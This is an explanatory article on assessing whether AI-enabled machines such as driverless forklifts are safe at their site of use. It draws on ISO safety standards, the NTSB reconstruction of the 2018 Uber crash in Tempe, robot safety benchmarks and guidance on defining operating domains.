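# Assessing whether an AI-enabled machine is safe where it will be used

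## What is assessed: the machine, its task, its surroundings and the people near it

Assessing the safety of a machine that relies on a trained model means judging whether it is safe enough to use in a particular place, for a particular task, among the people who will be near it. Such machines include driverless forklifts, mining trucks and robotaxis, as well as a saw that stops its blade when a sensor system detects a hand. Engineers assessed the safety of machines long before any contained a trained model, and most of their vocabulary and methods still apply. The biggest change is that nobody can write down in full what the trained part should do.

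Much of the vocabulary comes from *Safety of machinery* (2010), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that engineers cite as ISO 12100. The 2010 edition is still in force, but ISO is revising it and has circulated a draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025), that mentions artificial intelligence for the first time. According to the Italian trade site Certifico, voting on a later draft closed on 15 September 2026, so the wording may still change.

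Everything that follows uses one invented example. A warehouse operates 20 driverless forklifts for 6,000 hours a year each, or 120,000 machine hours in total. On average, each forklift has one encounter with a person every two hours, meaning that someone comes close enough to the moving forklift to be hit if it does not respond. That makes 60,000 encounters a year, or about 164 a day. Each forklift has a camera-based person detector, which is a trained model, and a separate laser scanner, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of the forklift and involves no training. Either one can trigger the brakes. All the numbers are invented and round enough to calculate with by hand.

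| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Linked parts with a drive system, at least one of them moving, that serve a specific application | A driverless forklift is a machine, and a fleet under one controller can count as a single machine too. |
| Learned component | A part of the machine whose behaviour comes from training on data | Engineers trained the forklift's person detector on labelled camera images. |
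| Safety function | A function whose failure can immediately increase risk | The forklift stops when a person is in its path. |
| Harm | Injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment where the assessment includes it | A forklift breaks a worker's ankle. |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A moving forklift can crush a person against a rack. |
| Exposure | How often people or property are in a position to be harmed, counted in encounters, hours or miles | The fleet has 60,000 encounters with people a year. |
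| Risk | The combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is | A monthly bruise and a death once in decades are different risks from the same truck. |

The clause about property is there because sources define harm differently. ISO 12100 covers only harm to people. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, also includes harm to property and the environment. An assessor has to choose a definition and state it. For example, a forklift that keeps knocking over racking at night in an empty building does a lot of harm under the wider definition but none under ISO 12100's.

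Likelihood needs unpacking too. In its 2025 draft ISO makes it depend on people's exposure to the hazard, on the occurrence of a hazardous event, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the forklifts one can treat these as factors to multiply, which is a simplification but a useful one:

injuries per year = encounters per year × chance that the forklift responds wrongly × chance that nothing else averts the injury

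If the two chances multiply out to one in 60,000, the fleet injures one person a year on average. Real assessments often lack the data for this calculation, and ISO accepts that in many applications only a qualitative estimate is possible. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) gives the textbook formula, likelihood times severity, but denies that risk is an objective quantity that can simply be calculated, because it depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of the training data and how people will really use the machine. That seems right, but the calculation is still useful because the assessor has to state the basis for each factor.

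### Why safety belongs to the whole arrangement

A machine can be unsafe even when all its parts are reliable. In ISO's sense, a part is reliable if it performs its required function under specified conditions, for a given period, without failing. Suppose that every part of the forklift works as required: the detector recognises a person in time, the controller signals for full braking, and the brakes deliver it. The warehouse staff have stacked the load exactly as their packing rule requires, but whoever wrote that rule assumed gentler braking, so the load slides off the forks and onto the person.

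The textbook chapter *Safety* lists this pattern, an unanticipated interaction between components that each work as specified, among the reasons reliability is usually insufficient. The others are wrong assumptions and operation outside the conditions the designers specified. The chapter also borrows an example from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, in which greater reliability can make an accident worse. Thicker walls make a pressurized tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but when it does burst, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas early prevents dangerous pressure from building up, even in a tank with thinner, less reliable walls.

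A system can be safe even if its parts are unreliable. The forklift's detector will miss some people, but a miss need not hurt anyone if the scanner stops the truck and the truck is moving slowly enough to stop in time. This protection fails if a single circumstance defeats both devices, so an assessor has to look for such circumstances before treating two devices as safer than one. A better detector still helps, because safety then depends on the scanner alone less often.

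The machine's surroundings are as much a part of what is assessed as its components. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, give the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, whose trains operate without direct human control and have a good safety record. Physical barriers control people's access to the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic, so the trains encounter only a small part of what a robotaxi encounters on an ordinary street. The same group also imagines one humanoid robot working as a carer in a retirement home and as a factory hand. Even if the hardware is identical, the hazards and the measures against them differ. A certificate for "the robot" would therefore be hard to interpret without a statement of where it works.

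People near the machine also differ in how much they know about its hazards. ISO separates those who probably know them, such as operators of neighbouring machines, from office staff who know the site's rules but little about the machine, and from visitors and children who may know neither. The forklift fleet could run for years around trained pickers before a school party visits on an open day. The task also affects the risk. Besides normal production, ISO's list of tasks includes clearing jams, cleaning and fault-finding, which may require someone to reach into a space that everyone otherwise keeps clear of.

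### Breakdowns and performance limits

Functional safety deals with harm that starts with a breakdown, such as a forklift hitting somebody because a cable to its laser scanner had worked loose. Engineers search systematically for possible faults and failures and design the system to stay safe when they occur. The basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which applies to electronic and programmable equipment in many industries. Assessments often grade the required performance by safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might be level 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls level 4. A higher level typically brings more redundancy, stricter design constraints and more rigorous testing. For machinery, ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of control systems. ISO 26262 applies to cars, and its part on the concept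 phase, ISO's *Road vehicles*, addresses hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour.

Even if the camera, the computer and the brakes all worked, the detector could still fail to recognise a worker crouching beside a pallet with low sun behind him. A search for faults would find none. The first edition of ISO 26262 expressly excluded the nominal performance of electronic systems, according to the scope statement on the website of BSI, the British standards body. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), which engineers cite as ISO 21448, fills that gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. The insufficiency can be in the specification, if nobody stated that the detector must recognise crouching people, or in performance, if somebody did state it but the detector is not good enough. Crouching and glare are triggering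 conditions here, which are circumstances that expose a weakness in a system that has not broken down.

ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, and ISO 12100 divides the subject differently. In ISO 12100, a malfunction is any failure of the machine to perform an intended function, whatever the cause. The causes listed in the ISO draft range from failed components and software errors to damaged floors, and now include "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence". That phrase fits a model that keeps changing in use. A detector that never changes and overlooks the crouching worker every time would have to fall under design deficiency or surrounding conditions.

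The division in the road vehicle standards is more useful for a learned component. The 2010 edition of ISO 12100 defines a failure as the end of an item's ability to perform a required function, and adds that the concept does not apply to items consisting of software only. A trained model is software, so the concept does not apply to it. The detector that missed the crouching worker never had the ability to detect one, so it had lost no ability since installation. Some cases fit both categories, such as a lens that gathers dust until the detector's weakness in dim light begins to matter, and an assessor should consider them under both.

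### What a learned component changes

An engineer can specify the pressure at which a brake valve must close, and a tester can check the valve against that figure. An engineer can also require the person detector to "detect every person", but nobody can define in pixels what a person looks like, so training examples take the place of a definition. According to the National Academies, the data specify how the component should function, and this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that an input lying between two training examples will get a response lying between their two correct answers. Some learning algorithms have trouble meeting this smoothness assumption.

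Habli describes a wider gap between what people want from an AI system and the tangible specifications developers work from. He calls this gap under-specificity, and worries that without concrete requirements, engineers and regulators have little to test the machine against.

Errors also remain after training, and the National Academies give several reasons. Camera images are ambiguous at a distance, in low light and in bad weather. Training data have gaps, and the people who label objects in the images make mistakes. Learning methods also tend to do worse on uncommon cases than on common ones. Finally, a model can learn to rely on a coincidence. Researchers found that a system for telling bears from dogs was using snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Similarly, a detector whose training images showed only workers in yellow vests might be responding largely to the vests.

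Moving a machine to a new place can therefore change its performance, even if the machine itself stays the same. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then used at a hospital with many more military veterans or rural patients. Cases that were rare in the training data become common, and the error rate rises. The forklift fleet could have the same problem in a cold store, where everybody wears a hood.

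*Safety* advises treating every model as an unreliable component and designing the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do not cause accidents, because models seem unlikely ever to become reliable enough for designers to ignore their mistakes. The National Academies agree that system design must allow for imperfect perception, but they also want better components. They judge that current ones "fall short of safety-critical standards" and that developers must redesign them to hold a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain, meaning the stated conditions for which somebody claims that the machine is safe. Both demands are reasonable, but better components largely depend on further research, so a warehouse manager who has to decide about 20 forklifts this year can act only on the advice about system design.

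### Capability and risk

Capability is what the machine can do. The forklift, for example, can lift a pallet, find the right bay and recognise a standing person across an aisle. Risk is the harm that using the machine can cause. The two are easy to confuse because some improvements in capability, such as a better person detector, reduce risk, but others raise it. A faster forklift moves more pallets but also hits harder, and the manager may be more willing to send a forklift that copes well with clutter into aisles where people are working.

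Risk also depends on things that no test of capability measures. If the fleet runs behind locked doors with nobody inside, the 60,000 encounters a year drop to none. The forklifts' capability is unchanged, but people are at almost no risk until somebody goes in to clear a jam. Habli complains that the literature concentrates on overall AI performance and overlooks such context. ISO separates safety from capability by requiring designers to put the machine's safety over its whole life first, then its ability to perform its function, then its usability and, last, its cost.

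### The ISO 12100 sequence and the assessor's steps

ISO requires the designer to take five actions in a fixed order. The first four make up risk assessment, and the last is risk reduction.

1. Determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The forklifts carry pallets, but it is easy to predict that somebody will stand on the forks to reach a high shelf.
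2. Identify the hazards and the situations in which people are exposed to them.
3. Estimate the risk for each hazard and situation.
4. Evaluate the risk and decide whether it needs reducing.
5. Eliminate the hazard, or reduce the risk with protective measures.

The ISO draft keeps this order and adds limits on the use of artificial intelligence to the first action, giving the type of training data as an example. For the forklifts, an assessor would record at this step that the training images showed only people in yellow vests. The draft also advises putting resources into reducing risk rather than trying to estimate it with absolute precision.

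ISO's three-step method sets the order for reducing risk. Inherently safe design comes first. For example, the warehouse could move the forklifts' routes away from the walkways, or the maker could lower the top speed. Safeguards such as the laser scanner come next, for risks that design cannot sufficiently reduce. Information comes last, and includes instructions, warnings and recommended training. ISO uses this order because experience shows that measures built into the machine's design tend to keep working, whereas even good safeguards can fail or be bypassed, and people may not follow instructions. After each step, the designer has to check whether the new measure has created a new hazard. For instance, harder braking may throw the load off the forks.

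ISO 12100 addresses designers, who often do not control the site. McDermid and colleagues set out a process for autonomous systems that gives more weight to the site. It has eight phases and starts with the operating context. It identifies hazards scenario by scenario, because McDermid and colleagues consider any other approach unrealistic in a complex setting. One phase covers what happens when the machine operates outside its intended conditions.

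To assess a machine with a learned component, the assessor first describes where and how the machine will operate and finds what could go wrong there. The assessor then decides what risk is acceptable and what benefit counts, and checks the safeguards and the people who supervise the machine. After that, the assessor sets requirements for the learned component and checks that it meets them, tests in simulation and on site, and examines the operating record to see what it can prove. The assessor puts the argument and its evidence into a safety case for somebody else to judge. Once the machine is in use, the assessor monitors it and reassesses when the machine, the site or the people change.

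## Why one performance figure does not establish safety

Suppose the maker of the forklifts' person detector reports that in tests the detector found the person in 99.9% of encounters. The percentage for single camera images can be very different. If the detector misses one person in every thousand encounters, and there are 60,000 encounters a year, it will miss someone 60 times a year, or more than once a week.

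Those 60 misses could lead to many injuries or to none, depending on five things that the 99.9% leaves out:

- How often the situation arises. In a warehouse with 600 encounters a year, the same detector would miss somebody about once in 20 months.
- Which conditions the errors fall in. If most of the misses happen in one badly lit corner, the few people who work there bear nearly all the risk.
- How severe each error is. A miss counts the same whether the forklift is creeping up to a pallet or crossing an aisle at full speed with a tonne on its forks.
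- Whether the rest of the machine compensates. The laser scanner may stop the forklift in all 60 of these encounters or in none of them.
- Whether the test resembles the site. If the maker tested the detector in a different warehouse, even the figure of 60 is a guess.

The 99.9% also covers only one kind of error. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) distinguishes recall, the proportion of actual cases that a system labels correctly, from precision, the proportion of its labels that are correct. The maker's figure is recall, so it does not count false alarms. A detector that reported a person in every image would have a recall of 100%, but its false alarms would stop the forklifts from moving at all. False alarms also affect safety, because engineers may make the machine slower to react in order to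 reduce them.

### The aisles and the loading dock

Larwood and colleagues define accuracy as the probability of an acceptable response to an input "sampled from a given distribution". An accuracy figure is therefore incomplete without the distribution, meaning which situations the test contained and in what proportions. They recommend breaking accuracy down by group and comparing the development data with data from the place where the system will work.

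Suppose that 98% of the forklifts' encounters with people happen in well-lit aisles, where the detector misses 0.05% of people. The other 2% happen at the loading dock, where daylight comes through the open doors, people bend over pallets, and the detector misses 2.55% of people. The average miss rate is 0.1%, which matches the maker's figure. The last two columns show what happens if the dock's share of encounters rises to 20%, perhaps because the warehouse takes in more goods before Christmas.

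| Place | Miss rate | Encounters a year, dock share 2% | Misses | Encounters a year, dock share 20% | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisles | 0.05% | 58,800 | 29.4 | 48,000 | 24 |
| Loading dock | 2.55% | 1,200 | 30.6 | 12,000 | 306 |
| Whole site | 0.10%, then 0.55% | 60,000 | 60 | 60,000 | 330 |

At a dock share of 20%, the detector misses somebody 330 times a year instead of 60, although nobody has changed the model and the number of encounters is the same. The relationship is a straight line:

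overall miss rate = 0.05% + 2.5% × the dock's share of encounters

Even before the change, half of all misses happen at the dock, and a person there is 51 times as likely to be missed as a person in an aisle. The average doesn't show this because so few encounters happen at the dock. The textbook chapter *Safety* recommends separate test sets for rare cases because they barely affect overall accuracy. A test of 10,000 encounters in the original proportions would include only 200 at the dock. About five misses would be expected among them, but three or eight could easily occur by chance, so the maker would know the dock's miss rate only roughly. Averages of real outcomes, such as Waymo's crash rate for its whole robotaxi fleet, also mix easy places with hard ones.

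A robustness score does not establish safety either. *Safety* expresses robustness as the condition that a model *f* gives *f(x)* = *f(x′)* whenever two inputs *x* and *x′* differ by less than a set amount. For example, the detector should give the same answer when the image gets slightly darker. Somebody has to choose which differences count, and the condition does not require the answer to be correct. A detector that misses a crouching worker in every version of an image, light or dark, still meets the condition for that image.

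Even a full breakdown by place, light and posture would describe only the detector. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) endorse a call for research that relates the performance figures of AI models to measures of safety for whole systems. They add that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, takes the system's safety requirements as given and does not provide that link. Researchers are also still studying how to measure the safety of a whole automated vehicle.

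### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

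| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and moving along the neighbouring lane |
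| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system recognises an emergency but holds back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the system sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown |

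The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road. It instead predicted her path from how objects of the new class usually move. For example, a bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

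The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres from the point of collision and moving at 45 mph. Braking at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 29 metres. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, but a simple calculation that includes this limit still gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres.

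The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the collision by braking within those limits. The design then required a one-second delay, during which the system could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. No alert sounded when the delay began. Uber told investigators it had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. That was no longer possible, so the software sounded the alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

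In this encounter, a perception test would have recorded a success at 5.6 seconds if it measured whether the system had detected an object, but a failure if it measured whether the system had recognised a pedestrian. Neither test would have covered the one-second delay or the limits on braking. The system reported no sensor or system faults during the trip, so a search for faults would not have found the problem either.

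A perception test also would not have shown that Volvo's own emergency braking was off. Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but the NTSB agreed that switching off this braking without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

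The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Uber was counting on the operator to make up for the software's limits, so the system's safety depended partly on whether she was watching the road.

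Better recognition would probably have helped. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's own claim about one crash whose details it already knew. Several of Uber's other changes had little to do with recognition. The new software keeps an object's history when its classification changes, and it brakes as hard as its limits allow even when that can only make a collision less severe. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

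Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. The value of those trips as evidence about this danger depends on how often they included someone crossing in front of the car at night, away from a crosswalk.

### A benchmark for robots' safety judgement

A person detector answers one narrow question, but some newer robots rely on a general-purpose AI model to decide what to do. Their developers want to know whether the model understands, for instance, that a box may be too heavy to lift. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV for this purpose in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). Its second version, ASIMOV-2.0, is the work of Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*

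The first part of ASIMOV-2.0 has 319 short written scenarios, which an AI model generated from real reports by US hospital emergency departments. The model being tested picks the most likely injury, rates how severe it would be, and identifies how a proposed action would affect the risk. In the second part, the model answers similar questions about 287 generated videos and also identifies the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. The third part has 164 generated images, each with a stated limit of the robot's body, such as the heaviest object it can lift. The model has to point to objects the robot can handle safely, and commits a violation if any of its points lands on an object that breaks the limit.

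GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, leading models in September 2025, correctly named the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. The best score was only 74% for judging how an action would change the risk, and 66% for judging how severe an injury would be afterwards. Across all the models tested, violation rates in the pointing task ranged from 38.6% to 75%. The 92.3% figure alone would have given a far too favourable picture of these models.

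Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by 0.75 seconds on average, and a machine moving at two metres per second travels 1.5 metres in that time. The smaller, faster models generally did worse than the large ones. A robot may need a small model that can run on its own computer, and a large model's score does not show how well that small model would perform.

None of these percentages estimates how often a robot would make a mistake in a real kitchen or warehouse. Jindal and colleagues changed the proportions of injury types to cover rare ones better. This makes the benchmark better at finding weaknesses, but the average does not match the mix of dangers in any particular place. They also removed cases on which their human raters disagreed too much. This gave them reliable answers to score against, but a robot at work will meet ambiguous cases too.

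No robot moves during the tests, so they don't measure braking or collision force. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes Google's design, in which the model's reasoning is one layer and physical safeguards such as collision avoidance are another. Jindal and colleagues expect that closing the gaps they found will enable AI systems to meet standards such as IEC 61508. Better answers may be needed to meet those standards, but they cannot be enough, because a forklift's safety function includes everything from the sensor to the brakes.

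Google DeepMind announced a successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July 2026. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe requests from the model that controls the robot's movements, can predict if a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. These tests involve decisions closer to those a working robot has to make. The announcement gives no scores for the benchmark.

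In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Hansen and Xu write that the new reasoning model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models on two further tests, one of following safety instructions and one of detecting people nearby. They also report that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person was near and resumed work only once the area was clear. Yet in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in transportation and wherever a malfunction could foreseeably injure somebody. The warehouse would clearly fall under that restriction. A model can outperform all its competitors and still not be good enough for a job in which its errors could injure people.

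In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) shares Habli's complaint that assessments tend to overlook the conditions of use. She considers it intractable to evaluate the risk of a general-purpose model without specifying those conditions, because the model has too many possible applications. *ARC* (2026) makes a similar criticism of ASIMOV-Agentic, calling it "necessary but insufficient" because it neither certifies a whole system nor covers what a specific robot may do at a specific site. This criticism supports *ARC*'s own proposal to fill the gap with additional layers, but it describes the gap accurately.

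### What a single figure can establish

Despite these limits, single figures are useful. When several models answer the same questions under the same rules, buyers can compare them without relying on each maker's own demonstration. A salesperson can blame one missed worker on unusual light, but would find it harder to explain away failures in four out of ten trials. A few impressive demonstrations could easily have hidden the high violation rates that surprised even Jindal and colleagues.

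Figures also give engineers something to improve. Jindal and colleagues trained a model on only 200 further examples, and its violation rate fell below that of every major model they had tested. However, they generated these examples by the same method as the test, so some of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with that kind of image.

A comparison between two detectors holds only for the mix of situations in the test. Suppose a rival detector misses 0.12% of people both in the aisles and at the dock. If 2% of encounters are at the dock, the rival has 72 misses a year and the original has 60. If 20% are at the dock, the rival still has 72, but the original has 330. The ranking reverses once the dock's share of encounters passes 2.8%, so a manager choosing between the two would need to know that share quite precisely.

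A good score can establish that a particular version of a component made errors at about a certain rate on a certain kind of input. The assessor can then combine that rate with the number of encounters, the speeds and the other safeguards. A bad score can settle more, because a machine is unsafe if a component its safety depends on fails too often. If the forklifts relied mainly on a detector that missed 5% of people in the maker's own well-lit test hall, the manager could reject them without asking about the dock. That rate would mean 3,000 misses a year even if the whole warehouse were as easy as the test hall.

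*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) applies this reasoning to robots directed by language models. If a model cannot consistently keep within a numerical limit, such as halting when a person comes within half a metre, nobody should trust it with vaguer safety goals. But the paper also points out that a simple monitor without a language model can easily enforce such a limit. A bad score therefore rules out relying on the model to enforce the limit, but it rules out the whole robot only if nothing else can reliably do so.

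## Describing where and how the machine will operate

The forklifts' detector missed far more people when a larger share of encounters happened at the dock, so the assessor needs a written operating domain that states the conditions in which the fleet is supposed to be safe. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) explain how to write one in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. The first stage of this University of York guidance covers the domain and the scenarios inside it. The guidance is for developers, but an assessor can use the same steps to check a domain the maker has already written.

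### From the task to the surroundings

The developer first defines what the machine does on its own, which is often only part of the job. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot that delivers packages but needs a person to load and unload them. The forklifts drive, pick up pallets and set them down on their own, while people stack the loads and clear jams. If somebody also has to watch the machine and step in, the definition should state who is responsible for what.

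Next, the developer lists everything in the surroundings that could affect whether the machine does its task safely, including things unrelated to the task, such as an electrician's ladder in an aisle. An omission can cause harm even if the machine works as designed. *SecODD* (2026), which applies operating domains to software that defends computer networks, gives a hypothetical example in which the software detects a mass renaming of files, classifies it as an attack and cuts off the server. The renaming was part of an approved data migration, but the declared domain didn't list migrations, so customers lose a service unnecessarily.

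One way to find the relevant features is to work backwards from harm. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance*, did this for a car that parks itself after the driver has got out. They listed what the car's obstacle detection depends on, including light, the sun's angle and the weather. They then traced the events that could lead to hitting a pedestrian and noted the conditions behind each one. Finally, they gave the conditions units and limits. For example, heavy rain starts at 0.77 centimetres an hour, and visibility in the worst class of fog is below 60 metres.

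They also refined the limits using simulated drives and an algorithm that learns yes-or-no rules from examples. A person should check the resulting rules, because two of the published ones contradict each other. For the same light, fog and sun, one rule places all speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the domain, while another places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if the rain is below a certain intensity.

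### How much detail to include

Hawkins and colleagues want the description of an office robot's domain to state what doors and walls are made of. Listing only "doors" would not distinguish a wooden door from a translucent one, which lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, may not detect. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they want children and adults listed separately rather than as "people", because the differences between them affect safety.

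Too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable because each new feature multiplies the number of combinations. Ten features with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, which is about the number of encounters the forklift fleet has in a year. Fifteen such features give more than 14 million. Even if every encounter produced a new combination, the fleet would need 239 years to meet them all.

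A reasonable compromise is to split a feature only if the difference could change what the machine senses or how it should respond. The description can probably leave out the colour of the racks, but it should include the colour of people's clothing because the detector's training images showed only yellow vests.

### Scenarios, known and unknown

A scene is a snapshot, such as a robot and an office worker in a corridor. A scenario is how events unfold from there, for example when the two approach the same corner from different directions. Hawkins and colleagues use three overlapping sets to explain which scenarios a developer has to deal with: all those possible in the real world, those somebody knows about, and those inside the domain.

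A picker stepping out from between two racks is a known scenario inside the forklifts' domain, so the developer can analyse it and provide a safeguard. A child running down an aisle is also a known scenario, but the developer can exclude it from the domain, as long as the warehouse keeps children out or stops the fleet when one gets in. A trained worker might also lie down in a well-lit aisle to reach something under a rack. The domain allows trained workers in well-lit aisles, but nobody thought of this scenario when writing the list of scenarios.

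Unknown scenarios inside the domain matter most because the safety claim covers them even though nobody has assessed them. In such a scenario, the forklift has no reason to stop or slow down, since all the stated conditions hold. A condition outside the domain can at least trigger a stop if the machine recognises it.

A developer can reduce the number of unforeseen scenarios by identifying more of them in advance or by narrowing the operating domain, for instance by keeping people out of some aisles at night. Hawkins and colleagues consider a complete list of scenarios impossible for a complex, open place such as a city street, so they also want machines that can adapt safely to events nobody planned for.

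### A domain for the warehouse

A short domain for the forklift site might look like this, with invented limits:

| Feature | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Moving pallets between racks and marked bays at the dock | Driving into lorries |
| Place | Aisles and loading dock | Yard and cold store |
| People | Trained staff in yellow vests, whether standing, bending, crouching or lying down; escorted adult visitors in vests | Children; visitors without an escort; anyone riding on the forks |
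| Light | At least 100 lux at floor level, by day or night | Failed lamps; low sun shining into the camera |
| Floor | Dry or slightly damp concrete | Standing water, ice or loose wrapping film |
| Speed | Up to 2 metres per second in the aisles and 1 at the dock | Anything faster |
| Loads | Up to one tonne, overhanging the pallet by at most 10 cm | Heavier loads; larger overhangs, on the forks or in the racks |

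The domain has to include night work because 6,000 hours a year averages more than 16 hours a day. It limits overhanging loads because the laser scanner measures in a single plane near the floor and can miss a load that sticks out of a rack at chest height.

Somebody has to deal with each condition that the domain excludes. If it excludes low sun, and low sun shines through the dock doors every clear afternoon, the fleet will leave its domain each time unless the warehouse fits blinds or stops the forklifts there. Almost any machine can look safe if its maker excludes enough difficult conditions, so the manager should ask how many of the site's working hours the domain covers.

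Operating domains are easier to keep narrow on closed sites. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) describes a parcel and freight depot where vehicles travel at no more than 15 mph among a predictable mix of automated vehicles, human-driven vehicles and workers on foot. Conditions at mines change more. The Global Mining Guidelines Group's *System Safety for Autonomous Mining* (2021) lists changing dump locations, new mining areas and the mixing of manual and autonomous equipment among the things to consider. The description of a mining truck's operating domain can therefore become outdated even if the truck hasn't changed.

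### Checking the domain against the site

Hawkins and colleagues recommend that people with different kinds of experience review the scenarios, using simulations to help them understand what each description means. At the warehouse, the reviewers should include the safety engineer and the night supervisor, who knows which lamps fail.

Developers can also compare the scenarios with field data. Suppose the assessor picks 1,000 encounters at random from the forklifts' recordings and finds five that match no scenario on the list. This suggests that about 0.5% of encounters, or 300 a year, are of a kind nobody has assessed. The assessor adds the five to the list, works out what else they imply, and draws a new sample. A scenario that happens once a year has less than a 2% chance of appearing in such a sample, so the reviewers would still be needed even if every encounter in it matched the list.

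### Recognising the edge of the domain

Safeguards govern what the machine should do after leaving its domain, but it must first detect that it has left. A forklift can easily measure its own speed and position, but other conditions need a substitute measurement. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose domain sets a maximum intensity of rain. The car can't measure this directly, so it treats itself as having reached the limit when its automatic wipers switch to their fast setting. This is acceptable because the wipers switch at a lower intensity than the limit. At the warehouse, a badge reader at the visitors' entrance could show when visitors are inside, but it would miss anyone who walked in through the dock.

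Recognition can fail in several ways:

- The boundary may be vague. A farm robot's domain includes rain but excludes snow, and on a cold day the rain gradually turns to sleet and then to snow.
- Conditions may change too suddenly, as when a car meets a flash flood.
- Sensors can be slow or inaccurate, and they get worse with age. Developers can allow for this with a margin. A drone that is safe in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20, might use a simple limit of 12.
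- The machine may switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside", like a forklift crossing strips of sunlight at the dock. Making it treat itself as outside for a minimum time prevents this.

Recognising a boundary too early can also be dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an autonomous ship that hands control to its crew in a wide channel, when the crew may not be ready to take over. They want developers to consider the machine approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. For each case, developers should ask whether the machine might recognise the boundary too early or too late, report it wrongly, miss it, or maintain its assessment for too long or too short a time.

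A machine that fails to detect that it has left its operating domain may seem to work normally. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a hypothetical automated vehicle that can still drive outside its domain but can no longer bring itself to a safe stop. This has no effect until a fault occurs, when a safe stop could depend on luck. For trucks driving between freight hubs, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) suggests monitoring how often the system fails to detect snowfall, so that the operator can check whether detection works as well as the safety case assumes.

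The machine may be unable to perceive some features at all. *ADAPT* (2025) describes a real driverless forklift that works on construction sites in low to medium rain. Its map represents the shape of the surroundings, and its developers plan to add information that would let it prefer concrete to gravel or soil. Until they do, if its domain excluded soft ground, somebody would have to keep the forklift off it.

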